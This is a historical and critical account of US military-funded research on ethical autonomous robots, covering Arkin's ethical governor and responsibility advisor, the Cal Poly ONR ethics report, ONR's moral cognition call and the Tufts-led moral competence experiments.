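The fourth test is the one in which the governor weighs competing considerations. International law permits some harm to civilians if it is an unintended side effect of an attack and is not excessive. Arkin's team adopted a stricter principle, the philosopher Michael Walzer's "double intention", which also requires an attacker to try to reduce that harm.

The program begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every position from which the drone could successfully release that weapon and discards any that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates what the team called "carnage", a combination of damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If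 no weapon has an acceptable position, the drone does not fire.

The amount of collateral damage the governor accepts depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. It accepts none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The team made these limits up for the demonstration, but they show that a commander could turn a forbidden attack into a permitted one just by rating the target 5 instead of 2.

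### A convoy near a hospital

One of the 2009 demonstrations followed a simulated drone, armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs, on a mission to find and attack enemy forces. Arkin's team programmed the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

The drone finds a small enemy convoy inside one of the two zones where it may fire. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a parked taxi is to the south. The control software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it. The proposal passes the first test because the system has identified the convoy with enough certainty. It passes the second for now because the convoy is in a permitted zone and attacking it does not in itself violate a prohibition. It passes the third because the obligation to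 engage enemy convoys applies.

The governor then looks for a way to carry out the attack. It starts with a GBU-12 because the team's invented figures give that bomb a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. It draws three circles around each possible point of impact, for damage to buildings, enemy casualties and civilian casualties. It rejects one point because the hospital falls inside the circle for building damage, and attacking hospitals is prohibited. It rejects others because the bomb would damage the apartment building, and the convoy is not important enough to justify so many deaths. Eventually it finds a point where the bomb would damage neither building, and it gives permission to fire.

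The people in the taxi might still die, because no release point for the bomb would have spared all civilians and the rules allowed limited collateral damage for this target. "Ethical" in this system means lawful and proportionate according to the numbers supplied, so an attack that kills bystanders can qualify.

The program minimizes harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. By the same invented figures, a Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet, though the missile had only a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy. A human commander might have considered using several missiles to save the people in the taxi. As written, the program would not examine the missiles once the bomb gave an acceptable result.

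In another demonstration, the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin's team based the scenario on an event in 2006, when the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack at the second test and reported which rule it had applied.

### The responsibility advisor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is always wrong, because someone must answer for a war crime and it would be unjust to blame a commander for what the machine decided. Arkin and colleagues replied that people could accept responsibility openly and in advance, and they built the responsibility advisor to require this.

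The advisor controls access to the software for planning missions. The operator first enters his or her name, military ID number and last date of training, which the advisor checks. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved, then reads and accepts each obligation, which is shown in plain English with background material such as news reports of similar cases. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

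The design also lets one operator stop the robot from firing at any time, without giving a reason. Making the robot fire when the governor has forbidden it requires coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, and the system immediately reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues allowed for this because Walzer thought it permissible for leaders to break the laws of war when catastrophe was imminent, provided they accepted the guilt. They did not recommend using the override and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out.

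In the team's modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and tried to set up two missions, one of them at the cemetery. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The team was still studying whether people who used it would follow the laws of war more closely.

The advisor answers part of Sparrow's objection, because it would make it harder for an officer to say afterward that nobody had known what the robot might do. But blaming the person who signed is fair only if that person could reasonably have foreseen the machine's behavior. Arkin and colleagues recognized this, and they barred the ethical software from using kinds of machine learning that people cannot inspect. That restriction did not cover the perception system, which identifies the enemy for the governor. If the robot mistook a wedding party for fighters, an operator who had accepted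 every rule correctly would still have had no way to predict the mistake.

### The ethical adaptor

The governor evaluates each action before it happens, so Arkin and Patrick Ulam, another of the graduate students, built the ethical adaptor to respond when an action turns out badly. They turned a cognitive model of guilt into a calculation that would make the robot behave with more restraint based on the consequences of its past actions. Guilt here is a quantity in a program, and the robot did not need to feel anything. The idea had lukewarm support in the survey, where 49 percent of respondents thought guilt could benefit a military robot and 59 percent said the same of sympathy, while 75 percent rejected anger.

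The adaptor was the only part of the ethical software that could learn, and a robot that changes its own rules could make them worse. Arkin and colleagues planned limits on these changes. The adaptor would change only written rules that people could read, it would not change them through learning during a mission, and the operator would have to be told about every change before sending the robot out again. In his final report, Arkin called the result a proof of concept, demonstrated in a military setting.

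### What the team tested and what it assumed

All the demonstrations took place in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. Arkin and colleagues described the work as basic research and said that their rules did not fully capture the requirements of a battlefield. The project produced six technical reports, seven peer-reviewed papers, a book and 26 talks, including one to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots.

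The simulations showed that the governor could apply its rules correctly to the facts it received, but they did not test whether a robot could obtain those facts. In the cemetery demonstration, the drone had already classed the people as enemy troops, and the ground was already marked as a cemetery in the software. The hospital, the apartment building and the taxi were also known in advance. A real drone would have to recognize such places itself or depend on maps that might be out of date.

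Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption. In their later overview, they wrote that it was still beyond the state of the art in most situations. Requiring a minimum certainty score helps only if the score is reliable. If the perception system misidentified a target with a certainty score of 95 percent, the target would pass the first test, and no later step in the governor checks whether it is an enemy.

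### Could robots be more humane than soldiers?

Arkin's main claim, which he presented as a hypothesis to investigate, was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He said this to *The New York Times*, and the publisher of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, his 2009 book from the project, quotes it. He did not expect robots to be perfect. He thought it would be a significant humanitarian achievement if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same circumstances.

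The first half of Arkin's case is that soldiers often behave badly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he relied heavily on the Army Surgeon General's 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Mistreatment was about twice as common among troops with high levels of anger. Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training.

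Arkin also argued that robots could avoid some of the causes. They have no anger or fear unless someone builds it in. People under stress tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, but robots need not do this. Arkin thought this tendency had contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also have better sensors than human eyes and combine information from many sources faster. They could watch the soldiers around them and report crimes, which might deter some.

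Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching stranger is armed may shoot first out of fear of dying, but an army can risk losing a robot by having it wait to find out. The robot needn't see better than a person for this to work, but it must be designed not to kill to protect itself, and an army might not choose that design. Arkin and Moshkina's early definition of an autonomous robot included robots that used lethal force for self-preservation. By 2009 Arkin and colleagues held that an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own existence, though they admitted that nobody could guarantee it would be built that way. Waiting could also endanger any soldiers the robot was defending, so much of the pressure to shoot quickly would remain.

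The evidence about soldiers shows that their conduct could improve, but not that a robot would do better. It is also a poor match for the governor, which checks lethal force. The Surgeon General's figure for mistreatment covered hitting or kicking people and needlessly damaging property, and the crimes at Abu Ghraib were against prisoners. Replacing soldiers with robots might well prevent some of those abuses, but only because fewer angry people would be present.

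The main technical objection was that machines could not tell civilians from combatants. An artificial intelligence researcher with decades of experience wrote for SGR, a British organization of scientists, that the idea of robots deciding whom to kill terrified him, and that policymakers' understanding of the technology came from science fiction and myth. *No Evil Robots* also described sensing and control as not yet reliable enough, but warned that they soon might be. The difficulty is greatest where fighters wear no uniform. A camera may detect a rifle, but a farmer can carry one to guard his animals, and a fighter can leave his at home. Whether people are combatants depends on what they are doing and why, and sometimes on whether they are trying to surrender.

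If the objection is right, it undermines the whole design, because every rule in the governor relies on the identification of the target. A rule against killing civilians, for example, cannot protect a civilian whom the robot has classed as a soldier.

Arkin agreed that the objection applied to existing machines, and he listed better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. He expected faster computers, new sensors and networks of shared information to solve it eventually. He also pointed out that soldiers find it hard to tell combatants from noncombatants, so robots should be compared with soldiers' error rate rather than with perfection. A robot could hold its fire until it was certain enough.

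The reply about error rates is sound, but it needs figures for robots and soldiers in similar situations, and the project collected none. The expectation about sensors is weaker, because more data helps only if it shows the difference between a civilian and a fighter, and it may not show a person's intentions. Holding fire would protect civilians, but a robot that was rarely certain would be of little use to an army, and its commanders would have a reason to lower the minimum score.

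Arkin later put more weight on limiting where such robots would work. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports a talk in which Arkin told Army researchers that there was no prospect of giving machines human moral reasoning any time soon, and proposed narrow tasks instead, such as countering snipers, guarding a perimeter and clearing rooms. The objection is easier to meet for some of these tasks than for others. A sniper reveals himself by shooting, and a military perimeter can have signs and fences that keep civilians away. Clearing rooms seems a poor choice, because a family may be hiding behind the door and the robot would have only moments to tell them from the people it was sent to fight.

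## The Navy's path from an ethics report to a call for moral cognition research, 2007–2013

The Navy began paying for work on robot ethics about a year after the Army did. Its first project, at a university in California, produced a report on the risks and ethics of military robots. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) invited universities in 2012 to study how people make moral judgments and to give machines some of the same ability. The records show no direct link between the report and the invitation. The two came from different programs and list different officials.

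### An ethics report from a regional partnership

Patrick Lin and Keith Abney taught philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), and George Bekey was a roboticist who had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) credited two ONR awards, whose numbers date them to fiscal 2007 and 2008. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a shorter version, credited the same awards. It is unclear how much of the money went to the ethics work.

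The second award mainly funded work outside robot ethics. It supported a partnership between Cal Poly, government and local companies that ONR had funded since fiscal 2002, according to *The California Central Coast Research Partnership* (Opava, Arens and colleagues, 2011). The partnership did applied research of interest to the Defense Department and aimed to help high-tech companies grow in San Luis Obispo County. Robot ethics was one of nearly 30 projects. Others dealt with algae biofuels, an underwater robot for tracking squid, and long-lasting dairy products for soldiers. The ethics team told ONR that its work also met the program's other priorities, such as helping junior professors start research and attract later funding.

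Cal Poly's online entry for Lin and Bekey's *Autonomous Military Robotics* lists ONR as the publisher and records more than 24,000 downloads. ONR was willing to put its name to the report, but an award of this kind is weak evidence that naval officials had sought a study of robot ethics. A philosopher at a university with Navy funding is at least as likely to have proposed it.

Most of the report is about the ethics of using robots rather than machine ethics, but one long chapter compares ways of programming a robot to make moral decisions. That chapter draws heavily on a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the people who had named the field in 2006.

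### What the report was for

Lin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to guide research on autonomous military robots responsibly, not to "encumber" it. They feared a public backlash like the one that had held up research on genetically modified food. They were surprised that the Defense Department's 2007 long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics."

Lin and colleagues thought the subject was urgent because they worried that the military would field robots before the machines were ready. Congress had set a target for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In October 2007, a partly autonomous cannon in South Africa had malfunctioned and killed nine of the army's own soldiers.

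Like Arkin, whom they cited, they thought a robot did not have to be perfectly ethical as long as it broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do. They limited the study to armed robots because those were the most controversial. This excluded machines such as the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, which carries wounded soldiers to safety. Rescuing casualties would later be one of the main examples in ONR's call.

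### Rules, learning and a warrior's character

A robot that works in a narrow setting may not need moral reasoning, since its designers can foresee its choices and program the right responses. Lin and colleagues called this operational morality. A robot with more freedom will meet situations that nobody foresaw, so it needs functional morality, the ability to assess moral considerations for itself. These two categories resemble Moor's implicit and explicit ethical agents.

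One way to provide functional morality is from the top down, by choosing an ethical theory and turning it into a program. Lin and colleagues found problems with every candidate. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being, so they cannot govern a robot built to fight. Strict duties of the kind Immanuel Kant defended can lead to terrible results in situations that the rule's author did not imagine. Utilitarianism replaces rigid rules with the aim of producing the best consequences, but the robot might not finish the calculation in time.

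The alternative is to work from the bottom up and let the robot learn from experience, as a child does. Engineers could reward good behavior, or simulate evolution and keep the programs that behave best. But they would first need a measure of morally good behavior, which is the problem they were trying to solve. A robot that relies only on its own experience may also do badly in a new situation, and some learning systems cannot explain their choices.

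Lin and colleagues therefore favored a mixture based on virtue ethics, which is concerned with an agent's character rather than whether each act follows a rule. The virtues an agent needs depend partly on its role. A military robot would need to be fierce toward enemies, helpful to its own side and reliable at telling the two apart. Its designers would program some of this character as general patterns, and the robot would learn the rest. Lin and colleagues thought the idea should appeal to the armed forces, which already try to form character in their recruits and need machines that officers can rely on.

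That last claim conflicts with Lin and colleagues' warning earlier in the same report that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn. Character makes a person's conduct more predictable because we have long experience of people, but we have none of robots with learned characters. An officer might therefore have more reason to trust a robot that follows a short list of fixed rules. Arkin's team took that side when it barred its ethical software from using kinds of learning that people could not inspect.

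Lin and colleagues' proposal for the near future was still close to Arkin's position. They suggested programming robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, as a stand-in for a full morality, until engineers could build a virtuous robot. They thought this would avoid disputes about general ethical principles and the difficult question of how law relates to morality. They similarly dismissed the worry that ethics might vary between cultures, since the American military's own code "would be the standard for our robots anyway".

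This is a sensible answer for an engineer with a customer, but it assumes something many philosophers would want to debate. It also leaves a gap. Lin and colleagues themselves wrote that as a situation becomes more complex, no set of rules can anticipate everything, and soldiers have to use their own judgment. A robot that has only the rules has no judgment to use when they don't cover a situation.

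### Recommendations and the risk of serving as cover

Most of the report's practical recommendations had little to do with moral reasoning. Lin and colleagues called for rigorous testing, a gradual introduction of armed robots, more work on who is legally responsible for accidents, and enough openness for outsiders to spot risks. They considered distinguishing combatants from civilians one of the most urgent problems, and suggested exploring ways around it until it was solved. The military could use lethal robots only inside a "kill box", an area where it would treat anything that moves as an enemy. It could build robots that attack only other machines, give them only non-lethal weapons, or leave out any means of self-defense so that they had less reason to shoot. Designers and commanders would impose these restrictions, and a robot could follow them without any ethics of its own.

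Lin and colleagues did not support a moratorium, because most of the dangers seemed too distant to justify one. They also rejected the objection that robots would make war easier to start by sparing soldiers' lives. They argued that the conditions for a just war, such as self-defense and last resort, are the same whether or not an army has robots, and that if making war safer for one's own side were wrong, better armor would be wrong too. The second point is fair, but the first doesn't answer the objection, because the people who raise it worry that leaders with robots will be more tempted to ignore those conditions.

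The report also addressed a criticism that applied to its own authors. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey had warned that the military might cite ethicists' work to justify going ahead while doing little about the risks. Lin and colleagues accepted that this could happen but thought it would be easy to detect. They suggested looking at how much an organization spent on robot ethics and whether it ignored the experts' advice. The second test is better, because an agency that wanted ethicists only as cover would still have to pay them. Lin and colleagues also conceded that by the time anyone detected the problem, it might be too late for the people harmed.

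### A design with the hard part missing

In the second year, the team moved closer to machine ethics itself. Bekey and David Janzen, a computer scientist at Cal Poly, drew up a general software design for a military robot with ethical controls. Opava and colleagues included the design in their final report to ONR.

In the design, the robot's sensors send data to analyzers, which try to recognize things such as voices, faces or vehicles. Filters discard what seems unimportant. The rest goes to a shared memory called a blackboard, where each item can have separate scores for certainty and importance. The blackboard also holds the laws of war, the rules of engagement, the robot's orders and its mission plan. A decision component uses all of this to propose several actions, and an ethical approval component narrows them to one. The software then decides whether the robot may go ahead alone or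 must ask a person. Afterward the robot collects information about the result and uses it to adjust the other components.

The filters also raise an ethical problem. Suppose a microphone picks up a baby's muffled cry, but the analyzers cannot identify the sound and a filter discards it. The robot has then lost its best reason not to shoot. Bekey and Janzen suggested storing discarded data so that the robot could go back to it.

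In their main example, a robot on patrol estimates a 65 percent chance that there is a land mine to the northeast and a 35 percent chance that something small and alive, which could be a child or an animal, is coming from that direction. The robot could call out a warning, set off the mine while the creature is still some way off, or move away. But a small child may not understand a warning, an explosion could injure a child who is nearer than the robot estimates, and moving away would protect only the robot.

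The design shows which part of the software would make such a choice, but not how. Bekey and Janzen recommended no particular method for the decision component and said that parts of it might be impossible to build. Arkin's governor was much narrower in scope, but it was working software that his team was demonstrating in simulation at about the same time.

The team spent the rest of the second year mainly on building robot ethics as a field. It signed a contract with MIT Press for a collection of essays on the subject, outlined a university course and gave talks. It also listed press coverage in the BBC's magazine *Focus*, *The Times* of London, *Wired* and other outlets. Lin spent the academic year 2009–2010 as an ethics fellow at the Naval Academy, and he and his colleagues called the fellowship a direct result of the first year's research.

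They also looked for civilian money. In August 2009 they applied to the National Science Foundation. Two reviewers rated the proposal excellent, two very good and one good, which qualified it for funding, but NSF ran out of money before reaching it. So for a time, at least, the Navy was paying for work that civilian reviewers also thought worth supporting. The revised proposal, submitted in January 2010, asked for about $300,000 over three years, considerably more than the Andersons' SGER and EAGER grants combined. NSF later gave Lin and his partners nearly $500,000 to study ethical rules for cyberwarfare, as Stanford CIS's *Cal Poly Philosophy Professor Receives NSF Grant for Cyberwarfare Project* reports. One of the partners was the Naval Postgraduate School, so Lin continued to work on military questions with civilian money.

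### Paul Bello and other military support

The armed services also supported researchers who were trying to get machines to reason morally. The Air Force helped fund work by Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, on robots that would act only if they could prove from an ethical code that the action was permissible. Military funding supported MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University that imitated people's moral decisions, partly by comparing new dilemmas with stored ones. Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, developed software for the Navy that found new postings for sailors. He later worked with Wallach and Allen to extend its design into a model of moral decision-making.

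Paul Bello belonged to this research community before he became an important funder of it. He had written with Bringsjord about ethical robots as early as 2006, and he kept publishing about moral machines while he ran ONR's program in computational cognitive science. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of slides for a talk, Bello described the program's long-term aim as software that combines what a machine perceives with what it remembers, with special emphasis on understanding other people. He listed its main subjects as language, moral judgment and the recognition of intentions and beliefs. He envisioned applications including artificial teammates and systems that help people make decisions.

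His interest in morality grew out of this interest in other minds. One slide describes Juliet, an imaginary philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but to whom the black students in a new class never seem bright. Bello asked his audience what Juliet believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a black student should trust her. A robot that relied only on her words or only on her behavior would misunderstand her. To work closely with people, it would need some account of how words, beliefs and actions can conflict.

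Bello was the Navy's topic chief, but the questions he put to applicants were also ones that he and his colleagues had been asking in journals. The questions therefore came from researchers as well as from the military.

### What topic 23 asked for

Bello was the only official named for topic 23, "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", in the fiscal 2013 competition for MURI grants, the Defense Department's large awards to university teams. Moral cognition means the mental processes people use to make moral judgments. According to the Office of Naval Research, recent studies had found that these processes combine abstract reasoning, emotional reactions, foresight about consequences, and everyday ideas about other people's minds, freedom and responsibility. The office wanted applicants to organize these findings and build them into a cognitive architecture, a computer model of how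 the human mind represents and processes information.

The objective was to support "commonsense moral cognition" and the ability to explain it, especially where rules such as those of warfare "don't adequately determine a unique course of action". Lin and colleagues had left such cases open. Like Arkin, they had relied on the laws of war because these were already written down. ONR was now asking how a machine should choose when several actions complied with every rule.

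ONR required a working demonstration and suggested situations in which a teammate is wounded. A robot might help sailors control damage aboard a ship or evacuate casualties from the front line. While holding a hatch shut against flooding, for example, it might detect an injured sailor a few yards away. The laws of war require care for the wounded, but they don't specify whether the robot should let go of the hatch. A sensible sailor would consider how badly the person was hurt, who else could help and what would happen to the ship, and could explain the choice to the others afterward.

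These examples were only suggestions, and they don't establish how the Navy might use the results. The call mentions warfare as a field where moral decisions can have especially serious consequences, but it does not mention weapons or targeting. A machine that could judge well in situations the rules don't cover would be useful for evacuating casualties, and an armed robot could use the same ability. Because this was basic research, ONR did not have to choose between these uses.

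ONR wanted to know whether people would have more trust in a machine that gave commonsense explanations and reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment than in one that applied either a strict utilitarian calculation or a strict set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. It called this question "an area of intense interest". The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, used a strict utilitarian calculation, and Arkin's governor came close to using a strict set of rules.

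The question is odd for an agency whose forces depend on predictable equipment. If people disagree about a dilemma, a machine that reproduces their disagreement will sometimes do what many of them think is wrong. The question also combines varied judgments with explanations, which a good experiment would have to separate. People might trust a machine because it explained itself, even if its judgments were uniform. A machine that follows strict rules can also give explanations. Arkin's governor, for example, reported which prohibition had stopped an attack.

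A bigger difficulty is that people may trust a machine that isn't trustworthy, for example because it shares their prejudices. Research on what earns people's trust can help designers build robots that sailors will use, but it cannot show that the robots' decisions are right. The Andersons had at least tried to find out which decisions were right by asking ethicists. Topic 23 was mainly about how people make moral judgments, and much less about how they should make them.

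### The money and the competition

ONR limited awards under topic 23 to an average of $1.5 million a year for five years, and teams to six professors. A team of six could therefore have $250,000 a year for each professor, about two and a half times what Arkin's whole project had cost the Army per year. The limit did not make moral cognition a special priority, since Navy topics on ocean noise, on materials that control sound, and on sleep and memory had the same limit, and a topic on replacing rare elements had a higher limit of $1.75 million.

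Teams that wanted to study sleep or ocean noise also had to write a statement on defense capabilities, so the requirement in topic 23 does not show that ONR planned to put moral reasoning into weapons.

The Department of Defense (2013) announced 15 awards worth $105 million on 31 May 2013, an average of $7 million each. For the 16 Army and Navy topics, including topic 23, researchers had submitted 193 white papers and then 43 full proposals, or about 12 white papers and fewer than three proposals per topic. Most white papers therefore never led to a full proposal. The topic chiefs' advice on the white papers probably explains much of that drop, which gave officials such as Bello considerable influence even though others made the final decision.

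### Directive 3000.09 and Bello's later account

In his slides, Bello wrote that the research "responds directly to" Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, a reason that does not appear in the call. *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* (2013), a page from EUCog, a European network for research on artificial cognitive systems, places the talk at the network's conference in October 2013, after the competition had ended.

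The directive required the department to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but senior officials had to approve most of them before development and again before use. The department revised the directive in January 2023, keeping the requirement for human judgment and adding references to the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence.

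The dates make it hard to accept the directive as the original motive:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2012 | Deadline for white papers on topic 23 |
| About 22 October 2012 | Topic chiefs respond to the white papers |
| 21 November 2012 | The Defense Department issues Directive 3000.09 |
| 10 December 2012 | Deadline for full proposals |
| 31 May 2013 | The department announces awards |
| 24 October 2013 | Bello speaks at the EUCog conference |

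The directive came out 43 days after the white papers were due, and ONR had published the topic before that deadline. Bello may have known that colleagues were drafting a policy, so the dates do not rule out some influence. But the call does not mention the directive or autonomous weapons, and the directive requires human judgment and careful testing, not machines that can reason morally. It seems more likely that Bello already wanted to do this research and that the new policy gave him a good way to justify it to the department. The directive could still have affected the outcome, since teams had 19 days to mention it in their full proposals, which the government's experts judged after it appeared.

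The slides connect the research with weapons much more closely than the call does. Anyone who relied on the slides alone would conclude that the Navy began studying moral cognition in response to a weapons policy. The call is better evidence of the Navy's original purpose because officials wrote it before the policy existed.

In the slides, Bello said there was no foreseeable plan to remove people from decisions about lethal force. He argued that targeting should not be the focus and pointed instead to disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots. His statement about lethal force described the department's plans at the time, though, and the directive allowed for those plans to change.

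He also told the audience that "we must move past discussions about whether we ought to build" machines that can deal with moral situations, because people were already building them. He thought the useful question was how to build them to do as little harm as possible. He agreed with another speaker that unintelligent autonomous machines are dangerous, at least when they work closely with people, and he saw his job as making them less dangerous.

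If the military is going to use autonomous machines in any case, it is better for them to notice when someone is hurt. But another slide weakens the claim that asking whether to build them is out of date. There, Bello described existing systems as "point solutions" that put military rules into formal language and had nothing like "general moral competence or commonsense". If so, researchers had begun to build only the narrow kind, and whether to build the general kind was still an open decision. If the machines had better moral judgment, commanders might also use them in places where they would otherwise have kept a person. Anyone who fears this has good reason to keep asking whether to build them at all.

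The winning team used the phrase "moral competence", which does not appear in topic 23, for the ability it set out to study. One of the team's leading members was Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who studies blame. Bello's slides include a diagram, which he credited to Malle, that connects blame to a person's beliefs, intentions and obligations, to negligence, and to what the person could have done instead. Bello told the conference that a robot would need such a model to understand what people think of its choices.

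## The Navy-funded research on moral competence in robots, 2014–2019

ONR's grant for research on moral cognition went to a team led by Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University. Tucker reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014) that the grant was worth $7.5 million over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, about fifteen times the annual value of Arkin's Army contract. The full grant was forty times the total of the Andersons' SGER and EAGER awards.

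### The team and its program officer

Scheutz directed Tufts's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, which would build the results into a robot's software. Bertram Malle's laboratory at Brown University would study how people make moral judgments, and Selmer Bringsjord's at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute would develop the logic. Tucker also listed Yale and Georgetown as recipients, but *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), a news release from Tufts, described their researchers as consultants.

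The grant came from the fiscal 2013 competition, but the project site at Tufts University dates it to 2014, and its number, N00014-14-1-0144, also points to fiscal 2014. When the Department of Defense announced the winners in May 2013, each award still depended on negotiations with the university. Two details connect the grant to topic 23. The sum is exactly the most that the topic allowed over five years, and an article from Rensselaer named Paul Bello, the topic's chief, as the grant's program officer.

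Bello continued to collaborate with Bringsjord after the award. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab lists two papers from 2015 that Bello wrote with members of the Rensselaer group, though it is unclear whether he was still the program officer then. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because few people worked on moral reasoning in formal logic and more senior officials made the final decision. But Bello screened the white papers, and one of the winners was his former coauthor.

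### What the team promised

Scheutz and Malle argued in 2014 that robots were entering society with almost no provision for moral behavior beyond avoiding collisions and following orders. Scheutz described moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about "the laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree". The Andersons had also wanted to keep machines to matters on which people agree. But Topic 23 had focused especially on cases that the rules leave open, about which people often disagree.

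The team's main example was a robot medic carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital. On the way it comes across a Marine with a broken leg and has to decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine may die from bleeding inside the thigh unless it applies traction, a steady and intensely painful pull on the leg. The robot then has to decide whether it may hurt him. Most people would find that decision easy, but deciding whether to stop is harder because it depends on who is waiting at the hospital and whether anyone else can help.

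The team planned to first identify the elements of human moral competence through theory and experiments, then express them in formal models, and then build the models into DIARC, an existing software architecture that connects a robot's perception, language, reasoning and action. Finally, people would interact with the robot and judge its decisions and explanations.

In an interview with Brown University, Malle said a morally competent robot might need to know the norms of its community, use them to guide its behavior, recognize when people broke them, and have the words to justify itself or apologize. His laboratory had already searched thesauruses and everyday conversations for a basic moral vocabulary, and was also turning his theory of blame into a form a computer could use. He did not expect this work to produce a single formula, because he saw human morality as a network of many processes.

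Bringsjord's group would supply a hierarchy of logics. At the bottom, a very fast check would examine every decision and flag the ethically charged ones. This check was modeled on the software behind Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The next level would combine deduction with analogy, and the levels above it would reason more slowly in more expressive logics. Bringsjord wanted the slower reasoning for situations that rules written in advance would miss. The arrangement would save time, but the robot would reason carefully only about problems that the fast check flagged. The filters in the Cal Poly design had a similar weakness.

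Tufts promised that the project would end with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically under changing conditions and with conflicting goals and values. Malle also planned to ask people who had interacted with a prototype whether they would put their loved ones in its care.

### Whether people expect a robot to sacrifice one person for four

Malle and Scheutz's groups published their first comparison of robots and humans in 2015. They used a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill four people unless someone sacrifices one other person. In two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, people more strongly expected a robot than a human to make the sacrifice, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. The paper won an award at that year's main conference on human-robot interaction.

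The team's later experiments cast doubt on the conclusion that people want robots to be utilitarian. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. Participants read that four miners were trapped in a train without brakes and that diverting it would kill a miner on a side rail. The decision-maker was a human repairman, a repair robot or a stationary artificial intelligence (AI). Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike, while the text stayed the same. Participants then learned what the agent had done and rated how much blame it deserved.

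The table shows how many more points of blame people gave for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die. A negative number means they gave more blame for doing nothing.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| First, mechanical robot in a drawing, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second, mechanical robot in a drawing | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third, mechanical robot in a drawing | +17.7 | −5.1 |
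| Third, no drawing | +30.7 | 0 |

The first experiment had 633 participants and supported the 2015 result, but only for the mechanical robot. People judged the humanlike robot and the AI much as they judged the human. The second, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the difference, and Malle and Scheutz reported this as a failure to replicate. The third had 423 participants and used a different sacrifice, in which the agent dropped a heavy cart onto the track. Malle and Scheutz counted it as a success and concluded that the pattern held in two of the three experiments.

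That count is generous, because in the third experiment the difference between the human and the mechanical robot had a p-value of .08, above the conventional limit of .05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) For the version without drawings, the paper reports .031, but its test statistic gives about .06 on the usual two-sided test. The effect of appearance is also uncertain. In the first experiment, only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human, but a direct comparison of the two robots gave a p-value of .11.

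Small changes in wording also affected the results. In the first experiment, the difference between human and robot disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, refused to treat an artificial agent as something that could be blamed at all. People may have no settled view of how a robot should act in such a case and answer according to how it is presented.

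In *AI in the Sky* (2017), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz took the question to a military setting, using a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the area the missile would destroy. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Bello had suggested in 2013 that this research should not focus on targeting, but the team was now studying a decision to kill.

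The first of the three studies recruited 720 people online. Of those who judged the pilot, 15 percent thought it wrong to launch and 26 percent thought it wrong to cancel. Of those who judged the machines, 28 percent thought it wrong to launch and 20 percent thought it wrong to cancel. Blame followed the same pattern once Malle and colleagues adjusted for people's general tendency to blame anyone who canceled. The difference was small, but it appeared again in a second study with 549 people.

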